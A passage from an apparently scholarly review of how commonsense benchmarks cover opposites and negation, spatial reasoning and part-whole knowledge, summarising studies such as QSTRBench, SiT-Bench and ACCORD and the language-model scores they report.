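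The answer is food security, because whether people have enough to eat is a separate matter from whether a meal will make them ill. A model that picks the option most closely tied to the scene, or that ignores the "not", will choose food safety or hygiene.

Knowledge graphs supply little of the material for such questions. ConceptNet uses the same Antonym relation for pairs like alive and dead as for pairs like hot and cold, although a fish that is not alive is dead, while soup that is not hot may be lukewarm. FrameNet, a database of typical situations and the roles in them, has an Excludes relation for roles that cannot both be filled. In its situation of placing something somewhere, for example, either a person or an impersonal cause does the placing, but not both. However, the 2021 study counts no distinctness facts from FrameNet, and some of the facts it does count are uninformative,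 such as the Wikidata entry that gives "non-food item" as the opposite of food.

The sources also differ in which pairs they list. Only 4,639 distinctness facts appear in both ConceptNet and Roget's, about a fifth of ConceptNet's total. Ilievski and colleagues matched concepts by their labels alone, so the true overlap is probably larger. Still, a benchmark built from ConceptNet would test rather different opposites from one built from Roget's.

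### Opposites and near neighbours in current models

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tested 17 language models without the help that familiar word pairs give. The models saw two dictionary definitions, but not the words being defined, and had to choose which of five relations held between the meanings: opposite, kind, subkind, whole or part. They had to answer with a single digit, without writing out any reasoning. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if both answers were right.

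The models did best on opposites, getting an average of 50% of the pairs right in both orders, compared with 22% of pairs linking a kind to its subkind and 3% of pairs linking a whole to its part. With five worked examples in the prompt, the figure for opposites rose to 73%.

But the models also labeled pairs as opposites when they were not. When a model gave a consistent but wrong answer about a kind and its subkind, it answered "opposite" 52% of the time. The test has 2,332 kind-and-subkind pairs and only 78 pairs of opposites. Multiplying the published averages gives roughly 160 kind-and-subkind pairs that a typical model mistakes for opposites, and about 39 real pairs of opposites that it gets right. When mistakes on parts and wholes are included, about one in six "opposite" answers was correct. These estimates are rough because the models differed a great deal.

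The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, reflects this. For opposites, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the best score, 0.72, while the related GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.44. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are noisy, since there were only 78 pairs. Luna's score fell to 0.46 when it had the five examples.

Their explanation is that opposites are alike in most respects and differ in one, so a model that detects only "similar but different" will choose "opposite" as the best available label. Random distractors can't reveal this confusion, so a model can appear to understand opposites when it has recognised only that two things are related but not the same.

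### Negation and exclusion

Models handle negation poorly even when they know the underlying fact. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, wrote 162 questions in four forms each and paired every prompt with a negated version, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which a model should complete with "mammal" and not "frog". Six openly available models gave the right word a higher score than the wrong one on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts, but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

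Nevertheless, adding the "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but in roughly half the shift was too small to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to late stages of the models' processing, which promote words that commonly go with the topic, as "frog" goes with "amphibian". When they switched off attention in those stages, so that the models could not draw on earlier words there, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. This is a model gap, because the models have the ability to handle negation but often fail to use it.

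A score on CommonsenseQA would not reveal this gap. Wang and colleagues report that two Qwen3 models scored 82% to 84% on that benchmark, while the Qwen3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored 55.7% on the negated prompts.

Larger commercial models have the same difficulty. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions from six existing benchmarks, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They looked only at cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly and recorded how often its answer changed under negation. The test is lenient, since almost any city would be a correct answer to the second question. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the answer that the negated question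 excluded. The six open models changed their answers in 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

Some of this repetition may be a reasonable response to strange questions. Few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The researchers checked the questions for grammar and clear meaning but deliberately did not check whether they sounded natural. Their strangeness doesn't easily explain everything, though. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and also when it was the answer they tended to give to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain but wrong about France.

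Yoon and colleagues conclude that the models weaken the original answer and strengthen a favoured one from the same category, rather than using the original answer to work out what to exclude. This fails when the shift is too small or when the favoured answer is itself the one to be excluded. If a model used the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain to exclude it, its accuracy would rise with its confidence in that fact.

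The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests the same negation written with a prefix ("improbable") and with the word "not" ("not probable"), and accuracy differs sharply between the two. Many antonyms are formed with such prefixes, so a benchmark that used only one form could make a model look much better or worse at opposites than it is.

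Yoon and colleagues also trained a model on negation, which gives a direct comparison with the 2021 method. They trained Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, on negated questions from one of their six benchmarks. Their method pushes the model away from its original answer, and pushes harder when the model had been more confident in that answer. The model's rate of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from the same benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five.

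Ordinary training on example answers did about as well by that measure, with 96.8% and 86.5%, but it did so by teaching the model a stock response. On the first benchmark, the trained model gave the same reply about 92% of the time within a category of answers, such as cities. A model trained on synthetic questions may similarly learn to pick the option that fits best.

With the newer method, the model went from failing about half of the negated questions to answering most of them correctly. This improvement did not show up in its average score on four widely used general benchmarks, which was 77.7% compared with 78.0% before. The flat score is partly by design, because the method penalised changes to the model's answers on ordinary questions.

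## Spatial knowledge: many location questions, little spatial reasoning

The evidence on how well benchmarks cover spatial knowledge seems contradictory. Ilievski and colleagues suggest that current benchmarks neglect both spatial knowledge and distinctness. But training on spatial knowledge raised their model's CommonsenseQA score by 18.3 points, and nearly half of that benchmark's questions came from AtLocation triples.

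The word "spatial" covers two abilities here, which explains most of the conflict. One is knowing where things usually are, such as butter in the refrigerator or a toaster in the kitchen. The other is working out position, orientation, containment or movement in a particular situation. Suppose the milk is on the shelf above the butter, the eggs are on the shelf below it, and somebody swaps the milk and the eggs. You can work out that the eggs are now on top by picturing the shelves, but not from knowing that all three foods belong in a refrigerator.

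CommonsenseQA has many questions about typical location, but nobody has counted how many need spatial reasoning. The AtLocation relation records where things are typically found. The "spatial" skill label means only that one thing appears near another, so it also covers questions about typical location. Oltramari and colleagues reprint a question that asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The answer is a bank, and the other options are a library, a department store, a mall and New York. Answering the question requires some knowledge of which buildings need guarding, but not of how the door turns. The river question with the upright cup does depend on orientation, so the benchmark contains some spatial reasoning.

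The training material in the 2021 experiment was also limited to typical location. Visual Genome, the collection of annotated images, contains precise relations such as (food, on, plate). But it has no general spatial relation, and Ilievski and colleagues explain that things in the same image region can be linked by LocatedNear instead. The example then becomes the fact that food is found near plates. A model trained on such triples learns nothing about "on" and "under", so its gain can't show whether a benchmark tests them. The experiment is therefore not evidence for Ilievski and colleagues' claim that benchmarks neglect spatial reasoning, though the claim may be true.

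### The shawl and the six steps

Three of the 2021 researchers gave a different explanation a year later, in the chapter by Oltramari and colleagues. They wrote that the spatial relations in the knowledge graphs are too generic to help with questions about position, orientation and motion. In their example from PhysicalIQA, the benchmark about handling physical objects, the question is how to wear a shawl, and the options are to place it on your shoulders or under them. The triple (shawl, AtLocation, shoulders) fits both options equally well. A model needs the relation "on", or a related fact from which it can generalise, such as that people wear jackets on their shoulders.

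(A model might also get the shawl question right because "on your shoulders" is a common phrase and "under your shoulders" is not. The example shows what the triple lacks, which is a different matter from what the model lacks.)

Visual Genome has the missing relations, so Oltramari and colleagues used it to train models in six steps:

1. They took the triples with a spatial relation from Visual Genome and kept those that occur more than three times, on the reasoning that repeated facts are common knowledge.
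2. They turned each triple into a sentence and removed the relation, so that "Bike parked near the trees" became a question with a blank in place of "near".
3. They sorted the relations into classes, so that a wrong option would not mean the same as the right one. "Above", "over", "top", "overhead" and "north" all went into one class, called ABOVE.
4. They trained RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 on these questions. Both models had already been trained on synthetic questions from all the other graphs.
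5. They picked out the spatially relevant questions in five benchmarks automatically, with software that splits sentences into phrases and software that extracts simple statements from text.
6. They scored the models on each whole benchmark and on the selected questions alone.

The method used here creates synthetic questions by removing the relation, so the model has to say how two things are placed relative to each other. These questions are closer to the shawl question than the 2021 ones were. The 2021 method removed the last concept, so the model had to say what is in the refrigerator or where the butter is.

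However, the third step loses some of the precision that the experiment was meant to add. In the researchers' example, a pedestrian "on" the street and a pedestrian "above" the street count as the same fact. This is harmless for a pedestrian, but a bird above the street is not on it, and whether two things touch is one of the basic distinctions in spatial reasoning.

In results that Oltramari and colleagues call preliminary, the extra training did not damage what the models had learned from the other graphs, but it improved the score on only one benchmark, SocialIQA, by about 2%. They took this to mean that Visual Genome's knowledge is "substantially misaligned" with the spatial questions in the other four benchmarks.

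The only improvement is a small and unexpected one of two percentage points on SocialIQA. That would be about 39 more correct answers on the 1,954 development questions, or about 23 if the figure refers to the selected questions. The paper gives no interval for the gain, but RoBERTa's earlier scores on SocialIQA varied by ±0.7 points between training runs. It is hard to see why knowing how things are arranged in photographs would help with questions about people's motives and feelings but not with questions about shawls. More practice at choosing between options could have produced the same gain.

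### Why the other benchmarks did not improve

Oltramari and colleagues' explanation, mismatched knowledge, is plausible. Visual Genome describes what is visible in photographs, such as bikes near trees and people on streets. PhysicalIQA questions are about how to do things, and a photograph rarely shows what goes wrong when somebody does them badly. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation some support. It reports on pairs of models trained from scratch on identical text, one with the accompanying images and the other with an empty placeholder for each image. Both were then tested on text alone. In the largest pair, the images helped most consistently with localization, navigation and planning, which all involve keeping track of where things are. The benefit for spatial relations and physical common sense was less consistent. Visual knowledge can therefore carry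 over to text and still do little for a benchmark like PhysicalIQA.

The loose selection of questions is at least as likely a cause. The next table gives the number of questions the software selected from each development set.

| Benchmark | Development questions | Selected as spatial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 800 | 66% |
| PhysicalIQA | 1,838 | 1,209 | 66% |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 1,142 | 58% |
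| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 431 | 34% |
| Abductive NLI | 1,532 | 1,077 | 70% |

By this count, three in five questions across the five benchmarks are spatial, including most of those in a benchmark about social situations. The 66% for CommonsenseQA is well above the 32% to 51% range from the hand-labelled sample, even though that sample used a generous definition. The chapter does not state the selection rule, but software that works from phrases and simple statements will probably accept almost any sentence with "in", "on" or "at". One SocialIQA scene in the chapter begins "in the school play, Robin played a hero in the struggle to death", and neither phrase with "in" gives Robin's physical location.

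Loose selection can hide a real improvement. Suppose, hypothetically, that only 120 of the 1,209 selected PhysicalIQA questions depend on position, and that the model gets 33 of them wrong. If spatial training corrected a third of those mistakes, the model would answer 11 more questions correctly. Its score would rise by 0.9 points on the selected questions and 0.6 on the whole benchmark. RoBERTa's score on PhysicalIQA varied by ±0.4 points between runs, so researchers could easily overlook such a change.

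The benchmarks may also contain almost no questions that need spatial reasoning. In that case a better selection would not reveal a gain, because no spatial training could produce one. Oltramari and colleagues support their method with an example that illustrates the difficulty. After the extra training, a model correctly chose to put the bread "into the toaster" and not "on the top of the toaster". The two options differ only in a spatial relation, but anyone who has read a few recipes can answer from the usual phrase, without picturing a toaster.

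Labelling a modest number of questions would help separate these explanations. People could read 100 of the selected questions from each benchmark and mark those that nobody could answer from typical location or a familiar phrase. If they found hardly any, the benchmarks would have an evaluation gap. If they found many, the next step would be to check whether the trained models improved on those questions in particular. An improvement would mean the loose selection had hidden it, while no improvement would point to the training material or the model. Oltramari and colleagues had not yet done a thorough error analysis when they published, and looked only at a small random sample of answers.

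### What a direct test of spatial reasoning asks

Researchers who want to test spatial reasoning can draw on a field that has studied it for decades, instead of searching general benchmarks. This field, qualitative spatial reasoning, covers reasoning about space with relations such as "inside", "touching" and "north of", without coordinates or measurements. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Dialectical language model evaluation*, list its main aspects as parts and contact (mereotopology), direction, size, distance and shape.

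The best-known system for parts and contact, RCC-8, has eight relations between two regions. The regions can be apart, touch from outside, partly overlap or coincide. One can also lie inside the other, either touching its edge or not, and these two relations each count twice because either region may be the inner one.

The standard exercise is composition, which means using the relations between A and B and between B and C to work out which relations are possible between A and C. For example, a plate seen from above touches a saucer, which lies on a tablecloth, well clear of the cloth's edge. The plate must cover some of the cloth, because it touches something surrounded by cloth on all sides. It may stick out over the edge, reach exactly to the edge or stay clear of it, and the other five relations are impossible. Working this out requires no knowledge of what a plate is or where people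 usually keep plates.

In early 2023, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo tested five chat systems through conversation. These were versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each through two interfaces, and Google's Bard. They chose conversation over a fixed set of questions because models may have seen published questions during training, multiple choice is easier since the answer is on the page, and an average score hides the failures. A questioner can also follow up a correct answer to see whether there is any understanding behind it.

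GPT-3.5 often failed at simple spatial reasoning. It agreed that a larger circle could be moved until it lay entirely inside a smaller one. When told that b was left of c and d was right of c, it could not say whether b was left or right of d. In another conversation, it was told that Mary left the car keys on the table, went for a walk, and came back to find both the car and John gone. GPT-3.5 did not connect the missing car with the missing keys, and suggested that Mary might use a spare set to drive the car.

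The two researchers scored just under 50 prompts. The two GPT-3.5 versions each gave 19 fully correct answers, and the two GPT-4 versions and Bard each gave 30. Explanations were often worse than answers, and Bard's were fully correct only 17 times. The researchers call their scoring subjective. They also deliberately steered each conversation towards a mistake, so the totals are not failure rates. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since all five systems have long been replaced. But the method showed that a system can give the right answer without the right reason, which a score from fixed questions could not show.

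### Compass directions

Later tests returned to fixed questions and used many more of them. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, generated 5,760 questions from six templates about people moving along lakes, islands, parks and roads. For example, the water is to the west of someone on the east shore of a lake, but to the east of someone on the east shore of an island. With eight possible directions, guessing scores 12.5%. The questions also vary how the person travels and whether that person is "I", "you" or "she", neither of which should affect the answer.

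The best of 28 models, OpenAI's o1, answered 92% correctly, compared with 60% for the best model a year earlier. But on the road template it scored 55%, the highest of the seven models that Cohn and Blackwell analysed in detail. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right. In 91% of its wrong answers, it was off by 90 degrees and named a direction in which the road runs. Cohn and Blackwell admit that the road template could be better worded, and they suspect that GPT-4.5 had been trained on their questions, which were made public with the earlier version of the benchmark. Accuracy also changed with the means of travel, which should not affect a model that works out the direction from the geometry. GPT-3.5 did best on walking and hiking and worst on unicycling, racing and driving.

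Models have since improved, at least at formal spatial reasoning. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that even reasoning models make mistakes when combining compass directions, but by then three models had made none in a larger test.

### Results by type of relation

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) is the larger test and currently the most systematic one in plain text. It has 1,806 questions about six systems of spatial relations and three of temporal relations. Each question describes the relations, then asks the model to reverse a relation, compose two relations, or say which relations could come directly next if the objects moved or changed shape. The model must name every possible relation and no others, so guessing is almost useless.

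OpenAI models' scores rose from 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% for GPT-5.2, the highest of the 32 models. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so newer models may do better. The table gives GPT-5.2's results on the spatial systems, averaged over three runs at its high reasoning setting.

| System | What it describes | Relations | Questions | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC-5 | overlap and containment | 5 | 35 | 95% |
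| RCC-8 | the same, plus contact and edges | 8 | 80 | 95% |
| Nine-intersection model | much like RCC-8, defined differently | 8 | 80 | 95% |
| RCC-22 | the same, plus hollows | 22 | 528 | 78% |
| Compass directions | eight directions and "same place" | 9 | 99 | 100% |
| STAR | numbered directions from a reference line | 9 | 99 | 100% |

GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was 92%, but based on the counts that Cohn and Blackwell publish, it answered about 98% of the temporal questions correctly and 86% of the spatial ones. Nearly all of its spatial mistakes (354 of 383 over the three runs) were on RCC-22.

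RCC-22 describes whether one object is inside, partly inside or outside the hollow of another. A spoon standing in a mug touches the mug and isn't part of it, but it is "in" the mug, just as butter is in a refrigerator. This everyday kind of containment, which thousands of AtLocation triples record, was the hardest for the best models to reason with. Some of the difficulty may come from having to distinguish 22 relations with long names, although GPT-5.2 scored 98% on INDU, a temporal system with 25 relations.

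The RCC-8 row also combines kinds of questions on which scores differ. GPT-5.2 got 191 of 192 attempts at composition right, but only 13 of 24 attempts at questions about which relations can come next when things move. GPT-5 made similar mistakes, mostly about whether two regions can go directly into or out of exact coincidence, so the weakness may be narrower than movement in general. Across all the models, questions about what comes next were the hardest of the three kinds.

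Models might answer questions about these systems by reciting what they know from research papers. Cohn and Blackwell tested this with o1 on RCC-8. The model scored 81% when the prompt didn't describe the relations, so it clearly knew them already. It scored 80% when the names of the relations were swapped, so it could also follow a description that contradicted what it knew. But its score fell to 53% when they replaced the descriptions with small diagrams made of text characters and the names with invented words.

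*QSTRBench* leaves out size and distance, the latter because Cohn and Blackwell considered the existing distance systems uninteresting to compose. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) fills part of this gap by asking models to find the symbols nearest to and farthest from a given point, or to reflect a symbol across an axis, on increasingly large text grids. *MindTopo* (2026) covers contact and enclosure by testing whether models that can see images recognise features such as separation, enclosure and knots. The strongest of these models did worse than people even at the easy level.

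### Rooms, routes and points of view

Tests based on formal systems cover the rules of space but leave out most of what happens in a room. Two benchmarks from 2026 describe scenes in words instead. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) contains 485 questions about descriptions that people wrote of photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and classrooms. Some descriptions use fixed references such as north and south, some are relative to an observer or an object ("to the left of the bed"), and the rest mix the two.

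The largest model tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 80.6% of the questions correctly. It scored 88.7% with fixed references, 76.4% with mixed ones and 58.7% with relative ones. The relative score comes from only 46 questions, but its 95% confidence interval, about 44% to 72%, is still clearly below 88.7%. The gap also remains within a single task, since on questions about where objects are in relation to each other, the model got 50 of 56 right with fixed references and 12 of 28 with relative ones.

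In one recurring mistake, the models relied on typical knowledge instead of reasoning. They were asked what is on the left of a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The answer is east, because someone who stands facing south has east on their left, and it stays there when they lie down backwards. The models tended to answer west, because left is associated with west on a map and in most texts. Most of the models tested were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and larger ones may make this mistake less often.

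*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed breakdown. Its benchmark, SiT-Bench, has 3,892 questions on 17 tasks. The researchers turned images of homes, streets, games and robots at work into written descriptions with distances and angles. People scored 74.4%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%. Random guessing gives about 27%. The table shows some of the tasks.

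| Task | People | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| real-world questions | 98.5% | 96.3% | 91.9% |
| depth and distance | 77.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| taking another viewpoint | 71.2% | 72.7% | 51.3% |
| compass direction | 81.2% | 57.6% | 22.4% |
| layout of a scene | 80.0% | 44.5% | 11.5% |
| rotating an object mentally | 68.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| hand and object in contact | 71.5% | 27.8% | 30.0% |
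| drawing up a map | 26.8% | 8.3% | 3.6% |

Gemini matched people on distance and on taking another viewpoint, though some of the distance questions may amount to comparing numbers, because the written descriptions state distances in metres. It was far behind people on the layout of a whole scene, and no better than guessing on how a hand and an object meet. The layout result fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that models handle neighbouring objects well but fail to fit them into one consistent picture. The map task is hard to interpret because people also did badly and the answer had to follow a strict computer format.

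The small model Qwen3-8B scored above 80% on CommonsenseQA in tests by Wang and colleagues. In its ordinary mode, without written-out reasoning, it scored 37.9% on SiT-Bench, about ten points above guessing. On SpatialText it scored 69.1%, and 56.5% where the description was relative to an observer or an object. Spatial reasoning can't account for the whole difference, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. SiT-Bench's descriptions, for example, are long and full of numbers. Still, a high score on CommonsenseQA, which has thousands of questions about where things are, evidently doesn't mean that a model can work out how things are arranged.

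## Part-whole knowledge: rare as a label, common as a need

Only 1.6% of CommonsenseQA's questions, about 196, came from PartOf triples, but 23 of the 100 sampled questions that Talmor and colleagues labelled by skill needed a "has parts" step. The opposite may be true of location, because thousands of questions came from location triples but many may need little spatial reasoning.

Very few CommonsenseQA questions have a part-whole source label, so judged by that label alone, part-whole knowledge would look like one of the benchmark's larger gaps. By skill label, though, it is as common as cause and effect, and only location is more common.

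A question can require knowledge of parts even if it wasn't written from a PartOf relation. For example, a crowd worker given (map, AtLocation, glove compartment) might ask where in a car a driver would keep a map. The source relation is labeled as spatial, but answering the question depends on knowing that cars have glove compartments.

A question can also have a part-whole label without needing part-whole knowledge. One PartOf question asks what to wear against a cannon, and the answer is body armor. The label comes from ConceptNet, which lists a cannon as part of body armor, probably because "cannon" is also the name of a medieval plate that covered the arm. The worker evidently took the word to mean a gun.

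### Three kinds of part

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of part-whole link, using examples from WebChild. A sunroof is a physical part of a car, a musician is a member of a duet, and steel is the substance of a boiler. Their part-whole type covers all three and includes ConceptNet's PartOf, HasA and MadeOf relations.

The three kinds lead to different conclusions. New York City is part of New York State, which is part of the United States, so New York City is part of the United States. A relation that always carries over like this is transitive. Membership often doesn't carry over. A violinist is a member of an orchestra, and the orchestra may be a member of a national association of orchestras, but that does not make the violinist a member of the association. The violinist's elbow is not part of the orchestra either. Substances carry over in a weaker sense. If a ship has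 a steel boiler, the ship contains steel, but it may still be made of wood.

Linguists have proposed rules for when the inference is safe, and Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, review two of them. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann split the relation into six kinds in 1987:

- component and object (handle, cup)
- member and collection (tree, forest)
- portion and mass (slice, pie)
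- stuff and object (gin, martini)
- feature and activity (paying, shopping)
- place and area (oasis, desert)

On their account, the inference can hold only if every link is of the same kind. A feather is part of a wing and a wing is part of a bird, so a feather is part of a bird. A branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but the second link is membership, so the branch is not part of the forest. Links of the same kind are not enough, though, because the inference fails in the orchestra example even though both links are membership.

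The linguist Alan Cruse argued instead that the inference stops wherever one thing is attached to another. A hand is attached to an arm, so the fingers are part of the hand but not of the arm. Under the six-kind scheme, all of these links are between components and objects, so nothing blocks the conclusion that fingers are part of the arm. Proietti and Lenci left transitivity out of their tests because they considered the question unsettled.

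Everyday wording makes part-whole relations harder to tell apart from other kinds. "Mary has a son" does not mean that the son is part of Mary. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) repeats a linguist's observation that people can call a table either a kind of furniture or a part of the furniture.

The 23 sampled questions all have the label "has parts", so the count does not show whether any of them concerns members or materials. A benchmark could have hundreds of questions with this label about physical parts and none about what follows from belonging to a group.

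### What the 18-point gain can show

In the 2021 experiment, part-whole training raised RoBERTa's CommonsenseQA score by 18.0 points, the sixth-largest gain among the twelve knowledge types. The gain is a poor guide to coverage here, because its middle rank suggests that the benchmark tests part-whole knowledge moderately well, which matches neither the 1.6% nor the 23%.

Even the higher count can't account for the whole gain, so part-whole training must have helped in other ways too. As calculated earlier, perfect knowledge of parts would add at most 12.7 points if 23% of the questions need it. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as 32%, but that would raise the limit only to 17.6 points.

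Part-whole training may raise CommonsenseQA scores partly by giving models practice at choosing between short options. Part-whole facts are also often facts about location. Anyone who knows that a sunroof is part of a car also knows where to find one, and ConceptNet's AtLocation relation includes some part-whole facts. Part-whole training could therefore help with CommonsenseQA's many location questions, which might explain why the gain from it is so close to the 18.3 points from spatial training.

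If facts about parts help because they are also facts about places, a model trained on them should improve more on location questions than on questions about causes. If they help because they give the model practice, it should improve about equally on both. To test part-whole knowledge itself, people could label all 1,221 development questions for whether they need a "has parts" step. If 23% do, that would give about 280 questions, enough to detect an improvement of ten points. The PartOf label marks only about 20 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy on them by five points.

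### ACCORD: chains made of known steps

Counting how many finished questions need each skill leaves a lot to the labeller's judgement. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead adds steps of known types to existing CommonsenseQA questions. It matches six of the nine skills defined by Talmor and colleagues to ConceptNet relations, each with a fixed sentence pattern. It leaves out the social, activity and definition skills because no relation matched them well.

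| Skill | ConceptNet relation | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|
| spatial | AtLocation | A appears near B |
| cause and effect | Causes | A causes B |
| has parts | PartOf | A is a part of B |
| is member of | IsA | A is a type of B |
| purpose | UsedFor | A is used for B |
| preconditions | HasPrerequisite | A has prerequisite B |

Next, Roewer-Després and colleagues used ConceptNet to infer which relation lay behind each development question. They found 607 AtLocation questions and only 13 for IsA, the rarest of the six relations. Talmor and colleagues had excluded IsA when they built the benchmark, but several relations can link the same two concepts, so an inferred label may differ from the original. Roewer-Després and colleagues then drew 13 questions for each relation and dropped four unsuitable ones, leaving 74. This raised PartOf from 1.6% of the questions to about a sixth.

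One of their questions asks where someone leaving the planet ends up first, and the real answer is outer space. They turned it into a longer problem in five steps:

1. They wrote a statement that links an option to a key term in the question, such as "outer space appears near the planet".
2. A program lengthened the link into a chain, in which outer space is part of a watch and the watch appears near the planet.
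3. The program built a chain of the same shape for every other option, so that a galaxy is part of a coat and an orbit is part of a story.
4. It put "not" into the last link of every chain except one. The coat and the story do not appear near the planet, but the watch does.
5. The model saw all the statements in random order, followed by the original question, and had to choose the option that the statements support.

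The program may join two steps only if they combine into a single step of one of the six types. Roewer-Després and colleagues went through 78 possible combinations and accepted 17. They decided by unanimous agreement and gave an informal argument for each, since common sense has no formal proofs. Four of the accepted rules involve parts:

- Hydrogen is part of water and water appears near the ocean, so hydrogen appears near the ocean.
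- A towel appears near a tap and the tap is part of a bathroom, so the towel appears near the bathroom.
- A feather is part of a wing and the wing is part of a bird, so the feather is part of the bird.
- A wheel is part of a car and a taxi is a type of car, so a wheel is part of a taxi.

The first example is from the paper, and the others illustrate its rules. "Near" and "causes" do not combine. A mug may be near a telephone, and a call on that telephone may cause an argument in another city, but the mug is not near the argument.

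The facts in the chains are deliberately absurd, because if they were true, a model could ignore them and answer from memory. Absurd facts also let the researchers make the same statements support either the real answer or a wrong one by moving the "not". In the second version of the planet problem, "pay debts" is part of a forest and the forest appears near the planet, so the correct choice is "pay debts". A model that reasons from the statements should do equally well on both versions, while one that answers from memory will do well only on the first.

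To make an absurd fact, the program chooses two concepts that each appear with a given relation in ConceptNet but are not linked to each other by it. Because ConceptNet is incomplete, the resulting fact could be true, but two randomly chosen concepts are seldom related. Absurd facts also make up for a shortage of linked facts in ConceptNet. Roewer-Després and colleagues found too few to build a true three-step chain for even one of their questions.

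### What the models did

Roewer-Després and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B on 2,864 problems, with chains of one to five steps and up to four irrelevant statements per option. All three models did worse as the chains grew longer, and much better when the statements supported the real answer. When the statements supported a wrong answer, scores soon fell below the 20% expected from guessing, which means the models were choosing the real answer despite the statements rather than just losing track of them.

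Irrelevant statements had little effect when chain length was held constant. When a single step supported the real answer, all three models did better than on the original question with no statements. Roewer-Després and colleagues suspect that the extra statement made up for flaws in the original questions.

ACCORD reports no results by skill, so it does not yet show whether models handle part-whole steps better or worse than causal ones. Somebody could work this out, since the data are public and each statement's type is clear from its wording, but the estimates would be rough because all the problems come from the same 74 questions.

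The scores are also weak evidence of what current models can do. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers limited GPT-4o's replies to 20 tokens, too few for it to write out its reasoning. Following five links through a shuffled list of up to 25 statements is much harder without notes, for people as well as models. The researchers did not test people but expect that they would do poorly under time pressure.

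These problems may also not test much knowledge of parts. A solver can answer the published examples by finding the one final link that differs from the others and following the repeated words back to an option. This works just as well if "is a part of" is replaced with a made-up verb. Part-whole rules determine which steps may be joined when building the chains, but a model may not need those rules to solve the problems.

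ACCORD's rules treat part-of as always transitive, so a branch would be part of a forest. Roewer-Després and colleagues assume that part-of links concrete things, but one of their own problems has "sitting quietly" as a part of "meditate", which links a feature to an activity. The transitivity rule probably has little effect on the scores, because each problem has only one chain without a contradiction. But it means ACCORD can't test whether a model knows when a part-whole inference fails.

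### Dedicated tests of parts and wholes

Few researchers have tested part-whole knowledge directly, and Proietti and Lenci call the relation significantly understudied. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) ran an early test in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* They asked online workers to draw diagrams of 100 everyday things, such as an egg or a flashlight, showing how the parts fit together. They turned the diagrams into 11,720 true or false statements, for example that a tree's trunk is above its roots.

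GPT-3 judged 53.8% of the statements correctly and Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, 59.5%. Answering "true" every time would have scored 59%. The models also contradicted themselves. One accepted both that an egg's yolk surrounds the shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk. When Gu and colleagues used a separate program to find the most probable set of answers without contradictions, accuracy rose to 70.3% for GPT-3 and 79.3% for Macaw. The program contained no information about eggs or trees, so the models must have had more knowledge than their separate answers showed. Most of the statements concern how parts are arranged, so the test partly measures spatial knowledge. The models did better on "part of" than on "above" or "behind".

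Proietti and Lenci tested the relation more narrowly. They asked GPT-4 and two small Llama 2 models questions such as whether the wheel is a part of the car. If a model answered correctly, they asked the reverse, whether the car is a part of the wheel. A model passed a pair only if it got both right. GPT-4 passed 69% of the pairs from ConceptNet, and 66% when it had to judge statements as true or false instead. Some of the failures may be due to the pairs themselves. Proietti and Lenci describe them as more technical than the pairs people listed in an older psychological study, on which the models did better.

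GPT-4 was much better at naming parts. Asked to list the parts of 847 objects, it produced 11,627, and 97.5% of those the researchers checked were correct. When they turned its list into questions, it answered correctly in both directions for only 81% of the part-whole pairs. A benchmark that used only one of these tasks would therefore give a misleading picture of what the model knows about parts.

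They also looked for a common "part of" pattern in the Llama models' embeddings. Pairs such as wheel and car had a consistent pattern within vehicles, as did other pairs within birds, mammals and buildings, but the four patterns were almost unrelated. The clustering in the 2021 study is consistent with this. Opposites formed their own group, but part-whole facts were not among the three best-matching types for any of the 13 groups. Ilievski and colleagues attributed this partly to the small number of part-whole facts.

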